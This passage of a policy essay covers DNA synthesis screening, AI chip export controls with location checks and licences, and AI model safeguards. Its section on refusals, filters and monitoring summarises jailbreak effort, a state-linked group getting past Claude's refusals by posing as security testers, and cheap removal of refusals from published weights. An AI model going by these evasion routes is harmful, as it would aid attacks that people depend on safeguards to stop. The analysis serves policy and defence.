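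Many small companies sell synthetic DNA, which makes gaps in screening serious. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that even careful companies can disagree about an order because they compiled their hazard lists independently.

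Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that a buyer picks suppliers at random. Each dangerous order then has a 28% chance of being filled (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If refusals have no consequences, the buyer will succeed after three or four attempts on average. The last column uses the nanofactory formula, s/(s + d), and assumes that half of all refusals lead to the buyer's capture.

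| Suppliers that screen | Chance that one supplier fills the order | Chance of success before capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% | 15% | 25% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

The inputs are invented, and catching half the refused buyers is optimistic, but the comparison still shows that without reports to the police, a persistent buyer is only delayed, even if every supplier screens and only one order in ten is missed. Reporting does little good when many suppliers never refuse an order.

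In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want governments and companies to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through, because a buyer who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid the other companies' checks. The new US policy reduces that uncertainty, because the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need in order to comply. A company's absence from the list won't prove that it is careless, but the list will help attackers choose which suppliers to try first.

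### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, without waiting for a delivery or sending unpublished designs out of the building. It also removes the outside company that would have screened each order, so screening has to happen in the machine itself or on a server it connects to.

The simplest safeguard for benchtop DNA synthesizers is to check the buyer once, at the sale. The 2024 US framework covered sales of these machines, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) lists reporting suspicious purchases among the manufacturer's duties. But a check at the sale doesn't cover the other people in the laboratory who will use the machine, which can stay in service after the buyer retires.

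The White House policy of 5 November 2026 goes further. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the machine must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. This is much like Phoenix and Treder's central controller. But a DNA screener, like the gun detector in a 3D printer, permits anything that doesn't resemble a known hazard. Biologists could hardly work with a library of approved designs, because much of their research involves making sequences that nobody has made before.

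The European proposal would require a screening mechanism in every benchtop DNA synthesizer sold in the EU. The machine would not be allowed to store the list of the most dangerous sequences unencrypted, or in any form that lets users extract it. The list could help someone who wants to cause harm, and the history of DVD players shows how hard it is to hide data in a machine from its owner. Keeping the list on a server avoids that problem, but the owner could still try to alter the part of the machine that acts on the server's response.

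The US policy permits limited offline use under conditions that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, will verify. Offline use is easier to restrict for DNA synthesizers than for nanofactories, because most laboratories can wait a day for a lost connection to return. The conditions will still matter, because an offline machine can't report anything.

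People could get around these controls by using older machines. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy covers only new machines and leaves the many already in laboratories open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. There are probably far fewer synthesisers than 3D printers, and most belong to institutions that can be located, so a compulsory exchange seems feasible if somebody pays for it.

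### Checking an order without reading it

Drug companies want to keep their unpublished designs secret from screening services, and the services want to keep their hazard lists secret from customers. Cryptography can protect both. A simplified example with small numbers shows how.

A standard calculation first turns each sequence into a number. In every later step, the computers divide each result by 23 and keep only the remainder. The server raises every number on the hazard list to the power of its secret number, 7, and gives the synthesiser only the results. A hazard with the number 5 becomes 17, because 5^7 is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 17.

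Now somebody asks the synthesiser for that same sequence.

1. The synthesiser picks a random secret number of its own, 3. It raises 5 to the power 3, which gives 125, and sends the remainder, 10, to the server.
2. The server raises 10 to the power 7 and returns the remainder, 14.
3. The synthesiser raises 14 to the power 15, which in this arithmetic undoes its own power of 3. The remainder is 17.

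The synthesiser finds 17 on its scrambled list and rejects the order. The server received only the number 10, which could have come from other orders with other random secrets. The synthesiser never received the server's secret, so it can't unscramble the rest of the list. As with digital signatures, a real system would need enormous numbers.

This kind of comparison finds only exact matches, so the list has to include variants of each dangerous sequence. A dishonest owner could try to work out what is on the list by submitting guesses and seeing which ones the machine refuses. The server can limit the number of queries, much as a nuclear weapon's lock limits the number of codes someone can try. Once an order matches, it can't stay secret, because a reviewer can't judge whether the customer has a good reason for it without knowing what it is.

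Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when a buyer splits an order among several companies, each of which sees only its own part. A bill in the US Senate would require companies to support methods that detect split orders while protecting customers' privacy, according to PRIA's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

### A flaw in the screening software

Screening software can fail even when a supplier uses it conscientiously. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports that AI tools for designing proteins exposed a weakness in the software. The Microsoft-led team distributed a patch.

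*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder test of four repaired programs. Two robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, which was better than the US framework requested. The other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz works for Microsoft, which led the original study, and four programs are a small sample, but the results suggest the repair worked. He still calls for new approaches because the design tools will keep improving.

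The weakness was a break-once problem, since an order that gets past a program at one company should get past the same program elsewhere. But screening companies can repair such a flaw more easily than console makers can. They update software on a fairly small number of suppliers' computers, whose owners want it to work, while Nintendo has to update millions of consoles whose owners may not want the update. The researchers who found this flaw also cooperate with the industry and had no reason to keep it secret. If a hostile group had found it first, the suppliers might have learned of it much later.

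Any fixed list of hazards will have trouble with designs that don't exist in nature. Mehta and Hopkins favour standards based on what a screening program can detect, and NIST has been developing such standards for several years. Under the new US policy, NIST will also send test orders to screeners and suppliers. Until now, the US government has mostly relied on suppliers to certify themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Road tests of Volkswagen cars showed how much a regulator can miss when it relies on self-certification.

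### The law in late 2026

Screening is still voluntary in much of the world. The table gives the position at the beginning of December 2026.

| Place | Rule | Who must obey | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | federal policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | recipients of federal money for life sciences | loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |
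| California | state law signed in September 2026 | sellers of DNA and benchtop machines | up to $1,000 in the May version of the bill |
| European Union | proposal of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | sellers, if it passes | up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| United Kingdom | guidance of October 2024 | nobody, as it is voluntary | none |

The US policy imposes screening through conditions on buyers. A university that receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesis machines only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

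Universities will take these penalties seriously, but they won't deter a criminal who has never applied for a grant. NTI points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that wants federal customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it to, and a supplier with only private customers can ignore the policy.

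Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would bind suppliers directly, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill and pass the result early in the next session. Until a law passes, a future president could revise the policy without asking Congress.

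California's law on screening DNA orders, AB 1864, became final on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). Legislators based it on the federal framework of September 2024. California State Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026), an analysis of the May version of the bill, describes a clause that ruled out later versions of the framework. The White House replaced the framework five weeks after the governor signed the law. If the clause survived the final amendments, suppliers in California will have to follow the old framework, and those that sell to federally funded laboratories will have to follow the new policy as well.

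The penalty in California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) also looks too small to change much by itself. Checking customers for a year must cost most companies more than $1,000. Reputable companies will comply anyway, but they were probably screening before the law. A similar bill in New York passed the Assembly in March and went to the Senate, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers* (2026).

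The European proposal is stricter. It would apply regardless of who paid for the research, and sellers would have to refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours. A company with annual revenue of €20 million could face a fine of €1 million. But the screening rules are part of a much larger bill on the biotechnology industry, so disputes about other parts of the bill could delay them. New Zealand's screening proposal has stalled because it is in a bill that also covers genetically modified organisms.

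A British supplier that doesn't screen orders breaks no screening law, but it could lose American business. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that rules for its market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This commercial pressure already seems to have some effect. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

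### Cost, delay and trade secrets

The most obvious objection to compulsory screening is its cost, which is hardest on small suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies could benefit from rules their smaller competitors can't afford. But when screening is voluntary, a company that checks its customers has to compete with others that save the expense. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, presumably for this reason. Outside screening services should help small companies, which can buy a check instead of developing their own.

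The government has to spend money too. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and that its funding is uncertain. Either problem could delay the entire policy, because suppliers can't use an approved screener until NIST has approved one.

Researchers worry more about delay. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes the policy, expects it to give universities' biosafety officers an enormous amount of extra work. Universities may also add approvals of their own, since one careless purchase could endanger all their grants. The screening itself needn't cause much delay. If a laboratory places 300 orders a year, 1% are flagged and each flag takes two days to clear, three orders arrive two days late. The European proposal would let a seller rely on a customer check for five years unless the orders changed significantly.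 But a scientist who gave listed material to a colleague at another institution would have to make the same checks as a company, which could slow ordinary collaboration.

Companies also worry that screening could expose their trade secrets. Cryptography can hide an order while a computer checks it, but US suppliers must keep records for eight years, and a thief who stole them would learn a good deal about who bought what. The European proposal would require only three years. Longer records help investigators trace a slowly prepared attack, so it isn't obvious which period is better.

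Gronvall raises the more basic objection that screening, though necessary, is only one tool among many, because people can modify DNA in other ways and don't always need to synthesise it from scratch. Mehta and Hopkins reply that synthesis is still the best place to intervene, since it turns a file into physical material. Both points can be true. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic, which screening can't prevent.

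## Controls built into AI chips and AI models

An AI model is also a file, a very long list of numbers, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A government that wants to limit what others do with AI can therefore control the chips or rely on safeguards that developers build into the models. The United States has so far controlled chips through a legal ban, but in December 2026 Congress was close to adding a technical control.

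### The export ban and the smugglers

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule risks up to 20 years in prison. The government has changed which chips it permits several times. In December 2026 it still allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, but not sales of the newer Blackwell chips, as Faisal explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

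Banned chips still reach China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, Reuters).

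The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged use of false documents and staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. If the charges are true, inspectors saw what looked like the right machines and left satisfied. The chips contained no control on where they could run, so nobody had to crack one.

Within two weeks, prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Nvidia told CRN, for *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that these people never got past its customer checks and received no chips from it. One failed scheme is little evidence of how many others succeeded. Another indictment, made public on 8 December,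 concerns a Chinese executive who worked with Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Court cases give only a lower limit on the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Including undetected smuggling, the median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the median estimate, investigators and journalists had found somewhat less than half of the smuggled chips, but the true share could be anything from a fifth to nearly all.

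Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but those can't easily explain a gap of more than $3 billion.

A buyer in China can also get around the ban by renting chips that stay abroad. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

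### Checking a chip's location by the speed of light

A location check requires a reply that only the real chip can produce, so a dummy server that looks real to an inspector can't pass it. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip and keeps a record of the matching public keys. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

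No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

150 × t kilometres.

| Round trip | The chip must be within |
| --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km |

Real signals take longer because light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so they can cause false alarms but can't hide a smuggled chip.

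Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a Singapore server in under 13 milliseconds proves that the chip isn't in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A chip in a data centre in Singapore or southern Malaysia should easily reply that fast. The check is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a one-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from a chip in China.

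The reply proves only that the secret key is inside the circle. Someone who copied the key out of a chip could keep the key in Singapore and send the chip to China. The chip must therefore hide a secret from its owner, as a DVD player does. Unlike a DVD player, each chip has its own key, so an attacker who extracts one key can move only one chip. Suppose that smuggling a chip earns $10,000 and extracting its key costs $15,000 in laboratory work. Smuggling then loses money, however many chips are involved. But if all the chips share a software flaw that costs $1 million to find, and smugglers use it on 100,000 chips, the cost falls to $10 per chip. The design therefore needs both strong tamper resistance in the hardware and software that the maker can repair.

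A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may have been taken off the network by a smuggler, burned out, or left waiting in a warehouse. If 2% of 100,000 honestly owned chips fail to reply on a given day, there will be 2,000 false alarms. An inspector would have to ask about chips that haven't replied for weeks and insist on seeing them or their remains. The check also can't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia that is rented by a Chinese company will pass every time.

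### Licences that run out

A location check may reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but it doesn't stop the chip from working, whereas a renewable licence would. In a 2024 paper, James Petrie proposed that an AI chip should run only while it holds a valid licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain amount of use. The chip checks the signature, subtracts its use from the allowance, and shuts down or slows sharply when the allowance runs out. Petrie calls the method offline licensing because the owner can carry the next licence to the data centre on a memory stick, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.

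The chip can count operations instead of measuring time, since its owner may be able to adjust any clock it has. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for AI. There are 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so a licence for 7.8 × 10^21 operations would last 90 days at full speed, and longer if the chip was sometimes idle.

A 90-day licence would remove nearly all of a chip's value to a smuggler. If the chip is used heavily for four years and then becomes obsolete, the smuggler could use at most 6% of its working life. In the terms used for car radios, the licence lowers the gain from the offence, while a location check mainly raises the chance of conviction.

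The licence does not show where a chip is. Someone at the regulator has to decide whether to renew it, and a smuggler could show that person the same false documents and dummy servers. Regulators could address this by renewing a licence only after the chip passes a location check.

Like a game console, the chip needs only a public key to check signatures, so it has no secret to hide for this purpose. But it must stop the owner from resetting the counter or reinstalling older software with a known flaw. Petrie thought that manufacturers could add a simple version through a software update, because public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary protections. He accepted that this version would be vulnerable to attacks on the hardware, but argued that these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Smugglers need thousands of working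 chips to build a large AI system, so this difficulty is a better defence for chips than it would be for a weapon, where cracking a single one is enough.

The central authority is the more worrying part. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license every smuggled chip. If an attack or a strike closed the licensing office for longer than a licence lasted, law-abiding data centres would shut down, disrupting the hospitals and banks that depended on them. Longer licences protect honest users from an outage but also let smuggled chips run longer before their licences expire. Nuclear weapons pose a similar "always/never" problem, since they must always work when authorised and never otherwise.

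### What Nvidia objects to, and what it has built

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement against putting "kill switches" and back doors in chips. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a single point of failure that hostile hackers would try to use. He pointed to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, which failed after a researcher found a flaw and buyers stayed away. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier to explain whether its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely.

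Reber's argument is strong against renewable licences, which would depend on such a mechanism. It is much weaker against location checks, because a chip that reports its position keeps working whatever the result. Nvidia seems to have accepted this distinction. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company announced software that lets data centres track their own chips, with no kill switch. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the product, Fleet Intelligence, also checks the chips' integrity and became generally available for free in May 2026.

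On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The tool lets a customer show government auditors the identity and location of its chips. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, a small number for a company that sells millions a year. The requirement doesn't apply to buyers who aren't in the cloud business, or who claim not to be. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had come to recognise that no company alone could stop smuggling.

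The industry has been more negative in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports compulsory tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not a neutral witness, but Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory for some customers supports his account. No published test shows whether tracking would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

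### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that indictments the week before had made the bill more urgent. By July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). That would greatly improve its chances of passing, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

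The plan had nearly succeeded by early December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the defence bill on 8 December, and that it would require businesses to track their chips. It would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Congress was expected to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

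The act requires less than its supporters and opponents often suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Either a signal-delay check or periodic visits to the data centre would qualify. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips. Because the department chooses the mechanism, the United States could meet the act's requirements without any new technical control.

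Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. The alleged dummy servers show why this matters. If 5% of a data centre's chips are missing, an inspector who tests 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding a gap (1 − 0.95^60). If the owner has a week to borrow replacements or set up convincing fakes, the chance may be close to zero. Requiring a signed reply from each chip during the visit would expose the fakes, but not borrowed chips unless the inspector also checked their identities against the sales records.

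The act does not require a kill switch to disable chips, but a manufacturer could still add one, and a later law could require it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. However, the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch". The Action Fund also argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports, since it could tell whether the chips stayed where they were sent. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where the worry is more about resale than about the first buyer.

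These controls won't affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved already, because their owners won't install tracking software. Those chips will be useful for several years. Congress is also considering a bill to reward and protect people who report export violations, which would be a cheaper way to expose deception. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A warehouse worker who helped to set up dummy servers, for example, could report details of the scheme that landmark servers can't detect.

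### Refusals, filters and account monitoring

Controls on chips limit who can run powerful AI, while controls on models limit what a user can get from it, for example by blocking help with a biological weapon. Hosted models run on the developer's computers, and customers reach them over the internet. Developers of these models commonly combine three kinds of model control.

AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Training makes a refusal very likely but not certain, because the model has no separate mechanism that blocks these requests. Many developers add filters, separate programs that read the request and the reply and block anything that looks dangerous. These filters are often smaller AI models. Developers also monitor accounts for patterns over many conversations, and can suspend a customer or call the police.

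If a model's refusals miss one dangerous request in ten and filters miss one in twenty, the two together would miss one in 200, as long as they fail independently. They often fail together, because a request in misleading language may get past both. At worst, every request that gets past the filters also gets past the refusals, and the combination misses one in twenty.

The line between cracking and social engineering is blurred in AI models. A user who falsely tells a model that he is a vaccine researcher is lying to get an approval, as GAO's investigators did, but the approval comes from a computer program. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group had got past the model's refusals by posing as a security firm doing legitimate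 tests. Anthropic detected the activity through its monitoring in mid-September, too late for some of the victims, and closed the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

Honest users can be hard to tell from impostors because security testers and attackers ask many of the same questions. In February 2026, OpenAI responded with a programme that gives verified security professionals wider access. This reduces the number of legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked, but impostors can also try to deceive the verification process.

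### How much effort the safeguards withstand

Testers especially look for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that gets a model to answer nearly every forbidden question of some type. Anyone can reuse the approach, so this is another case of the break-once problem. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later model. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied greatly between companies and between types of misuse.

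Anthropic has published figures for its filters as well.

| Test | Effort | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute, earlier model | 10 minutes of expert time | universal jailbreak |
| Institute, model six months newer | over 7 hours of expert time | universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, prototype filters, 2024 | an estimated 3,000 hours or more by 183 people | no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demonstration, February 2025 | an estimated 3,700 hours by 339 people | four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

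The hours aren't directly comparable, because the institute's staff do this for a living and many of Anthropic's volunteers did not. The prototype also blocked too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. The version in Anthropic's paper raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by less than half a percentage point, but it needed about 24% more computing power.

Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but it is still very little. If we assume a reasonable rate of $200 an hour for an expert, the cost rises from about $33 to $1,400. If the expert shared the result with 1,000 people, the cost would be $1.40 each. These safeguards will stop someone who acts on impulse, but not a well-funded group, unless something else catches it first.

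Monitoring may do that. In February 2026 the institute reported an automated attack that got past leading companies' filters for a few hundred dollars. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries, and the filters flagged many of them. A company that counted flags across accounts should notice such an attack early, though it might miss the attack if it judged each query separately. As with the nanofactory, a mediocre barrier becomes much stronger when failed attempts have consequences. Here the consequence is usually a closed account, a much milder penalty than arrest.

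### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model is easier to repair than a games console. The company can fix it for everyone at once, because no customer holds a copy that could miss the update. The company can also switch the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which cut off every customer for 19 days, until the models returned on 1 July. Being able to withdraw a model this quickly is useful if it turns out to be dangerous, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever can issue the order, so customers may want a model that nobody can take away.

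Many developers publish their models' "weights", which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable chips. Once a company publishes them, it can't recall them, revoke a user's access or see what people do with them. A leak has the same effect. In early 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

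When users run a model themselves, filters and account monitoring disappear, leaving only the refusals trained into the model. Removing these is quick and cheap. In 2023, researchers stripped them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The following year, researchers reported doing the same to two Llama 3 models on a single chip, one in a minute and the other in 30 minutes. Once one person publishes the altered weights, others can use them without repeating the work.

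Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK institute removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a fairly small model. The model still lacked most of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on the kind of text they had removed, whereas refusals can be removed in minutes. This is probably the best control yet for published weights. Like Craver's machine without fabricators, the model lacks the dangerous ability instead of having it locked. The approach has similar limits. A user can still give the model the missing information to work with, and it would be hard to remove knowledge of how to attack computers without making the model a worse programmer.

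Published models have usually trailed the best hosted ones by months. Safeguards on a hosted model therefore give governments and companies limited time to prepare for everybody to have the same ability. The delay is longer if developers also protect their unpublished weights from theft. There are few sets of these weights, and they are kept in guarded buildings, so they are easier to protect than machines in a million households. However, a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, which makes the theft harder to notice than that of a warhead.

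### When AI does the cracking

AI also changes the cost of breaking other controls. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

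The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into. But at $168 per attempt, a budget of $100,000 would pay for 595 attempts. Even if each had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 99.7%.

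Detection should sharply reduce the attacker's overall chance of success. If the defenders caught him and stopped him for good in 10% of attempts, it would fall to about 9%, by the formula used for the nanofactory. But stopping him for good is difficult, because an intruder who is disconnected but not arrested can start again from somewhere else for another $168.

AI will help with some kinds of attack more than others. The attack used earlier to illustrate the Common Criteria scale scored 18, or "moderate". If an AI system supplied the expertise and cut a month's work to a day, the score would fall by 10 points to 8, within reach of an attacker with "basic" potential. The points for restricted documents, access and specialised equipment would remain. AI is therefore likely to weaken software controls first, as the role of OpenAI's coding tool in the Switch 2 break already suggests. Reading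 a secret key out of an AI chip still takes a laboratory, manual skill and a supply of expensive chips that can be destroyed in the process.

The approval authorities look more exposed to attack than the machines they control. DigiNotar's signing servers were on a company network, and a licensing office for AI chips or a nanofactory's central controller would presumably be on one too. If an attacker can break into the office for a few hundred dollars, that sum becomes the cost term C in the earlier formula, and a chip that costs $15,000 to open adds almost no protection.

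Defenders can use the same tools. In early 2026 an Anthropic model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed them before most attackers knew of them. A manufacturer can search its own product for flaws before release, using the full designs. This advantage lasts only while the manufacturer can still change the product. Nvidia can update the software on an AI chip but not the circuits that protect the chip's key, so a chip made in 2027 may have to withstand the attack tools of 2032 with its original circuits.

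## Laws and agreements for nanofabrication

A lock that could withstand future attack tools would still control only the machines that contained it. Even if engineers knew how to build a safe nanofactory, the law would have to require every manufacturer to fit the lock and regulate the laboratories that worked with unlocked machines before then. Governments would also have to decide who approves designs and what to do about a country or company that builds an unlocked factory.

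### Forrest's four phases

David Forrest considered a ban and rejected it in an early proposal, written in 1989 for a course on law and technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers could hide the work in small laboratories, so no country could be sure that the others were complying. A ban would also have to cover a large share of ordinary science, because so many fields could lead to an assembler. And if only the democracies held back, a country without a free press might build one first.

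Forrest instead wanted controls that would tighten as the danger grew and end when it had passed.

| Phase | What exists | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no assembler yet | experts write safety standards, and security increases as the breakthrough approaches |
| 2 | assemblers, but no sealed laboratories | inspectors at the main development centres, and guards against theft |
| 3 | sealed laboratories | anyone may experiment inside them, but only secure factories make the approved products |
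| 4 | an "active shield" | most controls end |

"Active shield" is Drexler's name for an automated defence that would find and stop hostile nanomachines.

Supervision would be tightest in the second phase. Anyone planning a machine that could copy itself in the natural environment would have to notify a regulator first, much as American companies must before they make a new chemical. Inspectors would work in well-paid teams that changed regularly, which would make them harder to bribe. Forrest worried more about somebody stealing an assembler than about accidents. He also thought that the threat of lawsuits could not replace inspection, because no company could pay for the loss of the biosphere and there might be no survivors to compensate.

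Some of Forrest's rules would require a result, and others a particular design. For example, a rule could limit an assembler's copying to 20 generations. Engineers could choose how to meet that limit, but inspectors would have to test whether their method works. The limit is also loose, since 20 doublings turn one machine into about a million. A rule requiring a counter in the hardware would be easier to check but would discourage better designs. Forrest would start by requiring results, then require the designs that had worked best.

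The plan is weakest at its end. Nobody has shown how to build an active shield, and Forrest left open how much surveillance one would need. If the shield never worked, the third-phase controls would become permanent.

### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft rules that researchers could adopt without waiting for a government. Participants included Drexler, Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In the version of the resulting Foresight Guidelines that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, people should be free to have any product that doesn't threaten global security, but developers should share the means of molecular manufacturing only with "responsible actors" who accept the Guidelines. Companies that comply might get cheaper insurance, and those that refuse should find it harder to obtain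 technology and reach customers.

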